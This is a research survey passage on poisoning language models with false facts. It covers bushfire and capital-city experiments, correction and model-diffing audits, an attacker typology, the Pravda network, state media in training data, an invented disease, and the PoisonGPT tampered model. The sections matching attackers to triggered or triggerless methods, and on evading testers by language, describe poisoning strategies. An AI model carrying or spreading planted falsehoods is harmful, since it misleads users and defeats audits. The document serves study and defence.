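Asking a model for intermediate steps can reveal a hidden falsehood. One poisoned model gave the Chilean peso as the currency of Chile's capital when told to give only the answer. When told to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Over 231 questions of this type, answers gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when the prompt asked for the capital first, and once when it asked for only the answer. Only four of the prompts met all the conditions for a strict comparison, so the result shows that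 this can happen but not how often.

### A false story without its false number

Many real falsehoods are harder to define than a wrong name for a capital. Tian and Rizoiu took a false claim from Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires, which said that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. The police had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 with lighting fires on purpose.

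The researchers trained a small Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76 per cent of the training tokens. The model is Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendices. They trained one control on corrected versions of the posts and another on neutral text. They trained each version three times, and after each run it answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings.

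The poisoned models generated claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after the corrected posts. Ten of the twelve requests never mentioned arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 claims. The count varied a good deal between runs (5, 2 and 8 out of 12).

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number of arrests as 183. Others gave it as 13, 18 or 133, so an auditor who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

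In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

| Training passages | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 | 0 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 people charged | 0 | 5 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the number and the story independently. A fact-checker who knew the correct figure might approve the sentence "24 people were arrested for arson", because its only number is right.

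The researchers also asked the models how many people the police had charged, and used a fixed rule to decide whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. As training went on, the poisoned models gave 183 less often (3 of 48 replies, down from 22), but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Many of the later replies were 133, which is also above both limits. This is weaker evidence than the result for arrests, because the models trained on neutral text also produced 68 wrong decisions out of 96, and by the end no model in any group gave the correct figure of 24.

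### Correction with true text

Further training on other material did not repair the false default in these experiments. After 2,048 more updates on text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded under later training, but they made up a far smaller share of the model's training data. In the capital experiments, false statements made up about a third of the tokens at the highest of these doses.

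Training on true statements corrected the models' direct answers. In one version of the experiment, false capitals had replaced the true ones throughout the training text. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of comparisons and would have passed a factual audit. But their accuracy in the game averaged 10.8 per cent, below the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing. Models trained on the true capitals and then given the same correction averaged 88.4 per cent.

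Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the answer but not the decisions built on it. Results in an appendix suggest instead that the correction itself broke the poisoned models' ability to answer the yes-or-no questions. Before correction, these models scored between 81.1 and 93.5 per cent in the game, so most of their decisions did not need restoring. Afterwards, they said "true" about half the time whether or not that was right, and picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. It is unknown why the same training harmed the poisoned models but not the controls.

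The damage was much smaller when the false statements appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Correction then brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8 per cent, while accuracy in the game fell from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent. This case is probably closer to what would happen with a well-known fact, since an attacker who posts on the web cannot delete the true pages. Some trace of the poisoning still remained. When told to act as though the false capital were correct, the corrected models chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for corrected models that had never been trained on the false capital.

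The evidence on correction is narrow. The researchers began with nine combinations of model and type of fact, and only one, capitals in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, had controls that stayed competent throughout. Still, it shows that a developer should repeat the wider tests after a repair and put a clean model through the same repair for comparison.

Another, simpler remedy is to add an explanation to the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. When the prompt explained the difference between the types of legal action, none of the 12 answers from the poisoned bushfire models included the claim about arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

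### Comparing a model with another version

All of these tests start from a specific falsehood that the tester suspects the model has learned. A developer who still has an earlier version of the model can instead compare the two versions to look for what has changed, an approach called model diffing.

The simplest form compares answers by giving both versions the same prompts and having another language model describe how the responses differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method of this kind did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features. It also tended to report more abstract differences. Abstract descriptions are useful for finding a new habit, such as flattery, but less useful for finding a difference as concrete as a single wrong fact. Comparing answers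 also can't reveal the falsehood if none of the prompts leads to the topic of Texas.

Comparing activations may avoid this problem, because the effect of fine-tuning can show up even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at a middle layer, for the first five tokens of each sample, and averaged the result. They translated this average difference into the words it most resembled. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests, which made its answers more like the fine-tuning text.

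For a model trained on false advice about baking cakes, the words included "culinary" and "masterful". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote something like a scientific baking manual.

The researchers tested the method on 33 models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They gave the results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that had no activation data but could send 50 prompts did so in 39 per cent.

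For the false facts, success at this level meant naming the topic, such as cake baking, but not the false claim about oven temperature. Naming the topic may be enough in practice, because testers can then ask direct questions about it. The agent reached one of the top two grades, which required specific details, for only 30 per cent of all 33 models.

The method also worked when the comparison was with the original pretrained model, which had no chat training, so a developer does not need a copy from just before the poisoning.

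The method's main weakness is that diluting the synthetic documents with ordinary text weakens the trace. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting, because every fine-tuning document concerned the same subject and the model could improve its predictions by always leaning towards it. Adding one ordinary web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers the agent's average grade never rose above the level for naming the topic. *Believe It or Not* used the same equal mixture in its main experiments, and its models still held many of the false beliefs firmly. A poisoned pretraining set is far more diluted, so a planted fact could probably take hold without leaving a trace this method can detect.

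Comparing the model with an earlier version also doesn't help if both trained on the same poisoned pages, but a developer could compare it with another company's model instead. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of two different models using a shared set of features and identifies those found in only one. It found features for censorship and alignment with the government on sensitive topics in China, and for claims of American superiority. These broad attitudes affect many answers. A single false fact would be much harder to find this way, because two companies' models differ in many harmless ways.

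### A practical order of checks

No single test covers everything, so it makes sense to start with checks that can suggest a topic to investigate, then run checks that need a topic chosen in advance.

1. Compare the model with an earlier version, first by activations and then by answers to a wide range of prompts. This can point to a topic nobody had thought of. It would miss a falsehood that both versions share, and probably one heavily diluted in other text.
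2. Ask direct questions about the suggested topics and about facts where an error would be costly, in several wordings, and record both the written answers and the margins. This would miss any fact that is not on the list, and any fact on which the tester's own reference is wrong.
3. Request briefings, summaries and decisions that depend on the most important facts, including those that passed the direct questions. A person who knows the subject should read the results, because a search for the planted number or name would miss a false story told with different details.
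4. After release, screen answers against a trusted database where one exists. This reaches questions that no tester asked, but it would miss claims outside the database and would raise many false alarms if harmful answers are rare.

General benchmarks should accompany these checks to measure unintended damage to the model's other abilities. If a model passes all four checks but its MMLU score has dropped, the most likely cause is ordinary forgetting during training. Comparing it with a control model trained on truthful text would test this.

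## Which attackers each kind serves

A triggered falsehood can deceive people only when the trigger appears in a prompt. The attacker can type the trigger, place it in text the model will read, or choose ordinary wording that unsuspecting users will type. How the trigger gets into the prompt largely determines whether it is useful to an attacker who wants to mislead people.

### Who puts the trigger in the prompt

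An attacker who types the trigger is usually also the person who reads the answer, which is useful for getting something out of a model. Zhang and colleagues list a possible goal for each of their four attacks, and two of the triggered ones fit this pattern: stealing information from a chatbot's private instructions and getting help with illegal activities. The goal they list for the triggerless attack on beliefs is to promote a product, which only works if people outside the company see the false recommendation.

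The attacker can still deceive another person who acts on the model's answer. For example, the bank that Goldwasser and colleagues describe might approve a loan because the applicant had altered the application to activate a backdoor. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model could also put the trigger in the instructions that precede every conversation. But it could write the falsehood there instead, so the trigger would only help hide the company's intention from anyone who read the instructions.

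An attacker can also place the trigger in text that the model will read. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put the trigger for their gibberish backdoor on its own web pages. A chatbot that retrieved one of these pages would then produce gibberish, which would protect the publisher's material from reuse. A trigger in a web page, or in a document that a user asks the model to summarise, could switch on a false answer in the same way.

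A backdoor triggered by a retrieved page is a roundabout way to implant a false fact, because an attacker who can get a page in front of a chatbot can simply state the falsehood there. The backdoor works only if the attacker both implants it and gets the page retrieved. If the chances of these are 10 per cent and 20 per cent, and independent, both happen only 2 per cent of the time, whereas a page that states the falsehood reaches the model 20 per cent of the time. The trigger does help conceal the attack. The page need not contain anything false, so a user who follows the citation finds nothing wrong with it.

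A triggered backdoor can mislead the public without the attacker taking part in each conversation only if the trigger occurs in users' ordinary wording, such as a common phrase, a name or the language of the question. But such a trigger is much harder to keep secret. If a million people ask about a topic and one in 1,000 uses the trigger phrase, the falsehood reaches about 1,000 people. A tester who asks 1,000 questions in the same mix of wordings has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With a more common phrase, the falsehood would reach more people and be easier to find.

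An attacker can escape this trade-off only if the intended victims phrase their questions differently from the people who test the model. Language is the clearest example, since a developer who tests mainly in English could miss a falsehood that appears only in another language. Models already behave differently across languages without a planted trigger. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested open models on Russian disinformation and found that, in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian resisted it least and a model adapted for Russian rejected it most firmly. The effect of language can therefore be large and hard to guess from who built the model.

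Graf and colleagues also mention that an attacker could make a model answer certain ordinary phrases with nonsense, so that users get no useful information on those topics. This would censor a subject rather than spread a falsehood about it, and users would notice at once.

### Matching attackers to methods

The table compares five kinds of attacker. Documented campaigns support the first row, while the other rows are based mainly on experiments and inferences from those experiments.

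| Attacker | Access and cost | Reach | Deniability | Risk of exposure | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State campaign | own media and websites; cheap per page | everyone who asks, or speakers of one language | moderate, since it looks like publishing | high once investigators identify the sites | triggerless |
| Company promoting a product | websites and press releases; cheap | everyone who asks for a recommendation | high, since it looks like advertising | fairly low | triggerless |
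| Someone smearing a person or firm | public web; cheap if little else exists on the target | everyone who asks about the target | high if anonymous | high, since the target can ask too | triggerless |
| Supplier of a tampered model | the weights; cheap to alter, harder to get adopted | users of that copy | low, since the file has a source | depends on the inspection | triggered |
| Insider at a developer | training data or settings; little money, high personal risk | potentially all users | moderate if many people handle the data | records of changes | triggered |

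A state that wants to change what many people believe has no use for a secret trigger string. The string would also give investigators a way to link the state's pages to one another.

Triggerless poisoning suits a company mainly because product comparisons rarely have a correct answer, so a tester usually has nothing to check the model against. The effect may be small, though. In the larger models Graf and colleagues trained, most of the planted preference for one company disappeared during fine-tuning.

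An attacker who smears a private individual has little true text to compete with, which should make the falsehood easier to plant. But the target may well ask a chatbot about themselves and discover the smear. The attacker also can't be sure which parts of the story will survive, as the bushfire case showed.

The supplier of a tampered model already holds the weights, so it doesn't need to get poisoned data past a filter, but the model must still pass the customer's inspection. A single changed fact will pass without a trigger if the customer runs only general benchmarks. If the customer asks about that fact directly, only a trigger can hide the change. The supplier then has to get the trigger into the customer's prompts after the sale, which is easiest when the model reads text from outsiders, such as applications or emails.

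An insider may know which tests the developer runs and can pick a trigger that none of them includes. Some insiders also control the training settings, including the learning rate, which in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment determined whether a falsehood stayed tied to its tag. But companies keep records of who changed what, so an insider whose attack is discovered could be identified. A contractor who writes training examples has some of the same access but probably knows less about the tests.

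### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of poisoning by a state is Pravda, a network of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and counted over 190 sites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year.

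Few people seem to read these articles. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network was producing them for machines and called the practice "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group's researchers described only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

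In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.22 per cent and gave no real response in 18.22 per cent. Seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles, which suggests they found them through search.

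Reports of this test soon confused search with training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline but quotes NewsGuard on "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that Pravda's material entered the training data of major chatbots, which the NewsGuard results it cites could not have established.

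The main challenge to NewsGuard came from *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal. In April 2025 it put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim, 34 (8 per cent) referred to a Pravda site, and four did both. The study also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

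The researchers' explanation is the data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. All 34 references to Pravda came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts or from similar ones they had based on Pravda stories, which fits this explanation well. They argue that successful grooming would have produced references across all types of prompt.

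That argument is weaker than it looks. A model that learned a falsehood in training need not cite the site it came from, so counting citations mostly detects falsehoods found through search. Poisoning the training data should also work best on obscure topics, where little true text contradicts the falsehood, so both explanations predict false answers to niche questions.

In the study, Gemini's rate of 13.5 per cent in each city amounts to 14 of the 21 false answers, but nearly all the references to Pravda came from Copilot. Most of the false answers must therefore have had some other source, such as other websites, training data or invention. Asking the same questions with search switched off would have helped to separate these.

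For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for evidence of training on Pravda pages. It found 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. One monthly crawl holds about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up 0.002 per cent of it.

DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. The training data for the largest suitable open model, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. DFRLab instead gave the model the opening sentence of an older article by the Russian broadcaster RT, which falsely alleged secret American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that page at least 17 times in 2023.

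The same test failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from its main site, so a model apparently does not memorise every text in the archive. A model may also memorise an article without believing it, completing RT's sentences but still telling a user that the allegation is false. DFRLab did not test what the model believes by default.

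DFRLab and the Czech news site Centrum.cz support their warnings with the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. Those documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger, so the finding is little help in estimating how many Pravda articles would change an answer about Ukraine.

More recent reporting suggests that chatbots cite the Pravda network only occasionally. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found over 800,000 articles on the German-language Pravda site, but chatbots named the network as a source in only two of 30 queries. The published evidence shows that chatbots retrieve Pravda pages and that an archive that supplies training data contains them, but not that training on them changed any model's answers.

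The network's exposure has also led the developers of TildeOpen to exclude its domains from their training data. A campaign that needs millions of pages is hard to hide, and once researchers publish a list of its sites, any developer can exclude them.

### State media in training data

The evidence that training has an effect is stronger for ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 *Nature* study by Waight, Yang and colleagues, traced Chinese state-coordinated media from a training dataset to the answers of commercial chatbots.

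About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64 per cent) in CulturaX, a public multilingual collection, matched known state media texts, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24 per cent. A source with a small share of the whole collection can therefore have a large share of the text on the topics that matter to its publisher, and earlier sections suggested that the share within a topic matters more for a default belief.

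Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. This is evidence that similar material was in their training data.

To test cause and effect, the researchers gave Llama-2-13b additional pretraining on the state media. With as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model answered prompts in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the training had made no difference. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

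Nobody outside the company can repeat a commercial model's training, so Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3 per cent of pairs. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between countries is only correlational. Text written by ordinary citizens under censorship could produce a similar pattern.

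These experiments changed how favourable the models' answers were, but they do not show that a model learned a specific false fact. There was no secret trigger, although the language of the question acted somewhat like one. Someone asking in Chinese would get the more favourable answer without doing anything unusual, while an auditor who asked only in English might miss it.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched a list of state media outlets against another training collection, the large public FineWeb, and found 118 million articles from those outlets. State media supplied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of English pages in each crawl, but 17.8 per cent of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian.

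Some state media outlets have independent editors, and others are under state control. The controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the final jump happened because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers, which removed their pages from the collection. A state's share of the text on a topic can therefore grow without the state publishing more.

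These figures count publishers and do not measure false statements. The controlled group includes Voice of America, for example, because the database reclassified its parent agency in 2025. Li and colleagues trained no models on the articles. They tested the effect of retrieval instead, by giving four older models state media articles along with questions about who controls 251 disputed territories. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of 16 settings, rose in two and stayed about the same in six.

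### An invented disease

An individual can also plant a falsehood if the subject is obscure enough. Mind Matters' *AI chatbots fronted a fake eye disease and told everyone about it* describes how a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server in early 2024. The studies were about bixonimania, an invented skin condition that supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people who spent too long looking at screens.

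Several popular chatbots then described the disease as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. According to da Costa's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, ChatGPT, Copilot and a Google chatbot did so within weeks of the fake studies. If that timing is right, the chatbots most likely found the studies through search, because a developer usually needs months to collect data, train a model and release it. Answers from 2025 are harder to explain, because newer models could have trained on the preprints by then. No published test seems to have distinguished the effect of search from that of training.

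An invented disease is an extreme data void. No true text about bixonimania existed to contradict the preprints, so a model trained on them would have seen only the false account. A user who already knew the name and looked it up with a search engine would also have found only that account.

The falsehood also entered the medical literature. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints in a peer-reviewed article in *Cureus*, which the journal later retracted. Until then, the claim had a second and apparently more reliable source, which a chatbot could retrieve or a developer could collect even if the original preprints were blocked.

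### A tampered model on a public site

*PoisonGPT*, published by Huynh and Hardouin in July 2023, is an older demonstration of what a supplier can do. It describes how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, using ROME, a technique that edits a stored association directly. They edited the model's weights and used no poisoned training data. Both worked for Mithril Security, which had an interest in the subject because it was developing ways to prove where a model came from.

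Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023) reported that the altered model gave a false answer about the first person on the moon. The model otherwise behaved normally, and standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name that differed by one letter from EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

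The falsehood had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing could have found it. A supplier can therefore pass general benchmarks without a trigger, and needs one only to pass an inspection that includes the changed fact. *BadEdit*, described in the first section, shows that editing can also add a trigger.

The experiment is weaker evidence of whether people would adopt such a model. Users downloaded it over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Huynh thought most of them were researchers who knew about the tampering, and that probably nobody had used it in a real product. Getting an organisation to rely on the model would have been much harder than altering it.

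### Planting pages for search

Most of the documented cases in which chatbots repeated propaganda involve search, which probably takes attackers less effort than either kind of poisoning. A planted page can work as soon as a search engine indexes it. It does not have to pass the filters on training data, and the attacker does not need hundreds of copies to survive. The attacker can also check the result immediately by asking the chatbot. However, there seems to be no direct comparison of the effort required, and the page has to stay online and appear among the search results each time somebody asks.

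The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation and collected about 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* reports that 16.6 per cent of the answers used the organisation's material in a way that could help to spread the claims, while 52 per cent rejected them. Demos also warned that hostile actors could adopt the methods of companies that specialise in getting their clients' pages into chatbot answers. OpenAI replied that its model in the test was no longer in use and had never been part of ChatGPT.

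The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found higher figures because it deliberately tested topics that mainstream media had hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 per cent. But Claude presented the claim as true in only 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it (about 20 per cent of all 128), and Mistral did so in 48 per cent (about 34 per cent). In many of the other answers that repeated a claim, the model attributed it to Russian sources or added a warning.

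The usual reply is that a belief learned in training remains after the attacker's page is gone and affects even a model that has no access to search. Other models built on that model may inherit the belief. It also comes without a citation, so the user has no source to inspect. DFRLab adds that an operator can block a chatbot from retrieving a site, but removing the effects of harmful text from the weights requires a full and very expensive retraining.

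Both halves of that contrast are too strong. When GDI blocked 191 sites in a test on Claude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 of the 34 answers still agreed with the false claim, compared with 13 without the block, and the sample is too small to tell those results apart. Other pages may have carried the same story, or the wording of the question may have suggested it. As for poisoned weights, Tian and Rizoiu corrected a model's direct answers by training it on true statements, although this damaged other abilities in some cases.

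A false belief implanted in training may also matter less when the chatbot can search. On a well-covered subject such as the area of Texas, the search will probably return correct pages, which can override the false belief. In earlier experiments that Li and colleagues use for comparison, adding Wikipedia articles to the prompt improved agreement with Wikipedia in seven of eight settings. On an obscure subject, the search may return nothing useful or only the attacker's own pages, so the false belief would remain.

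An attacker who spreads a plain falsehood can use the same pages to target both retrieval and training, because a page that a chatbot retrieves today may enter a training collection at the next crawl. The Pravda network's pages have already appeared in chatbot citations and in Common Crawl. A campaign that already publishes this much needs almost no extra effort to try to influence training, though any effect is uncertain and may take years to appear.
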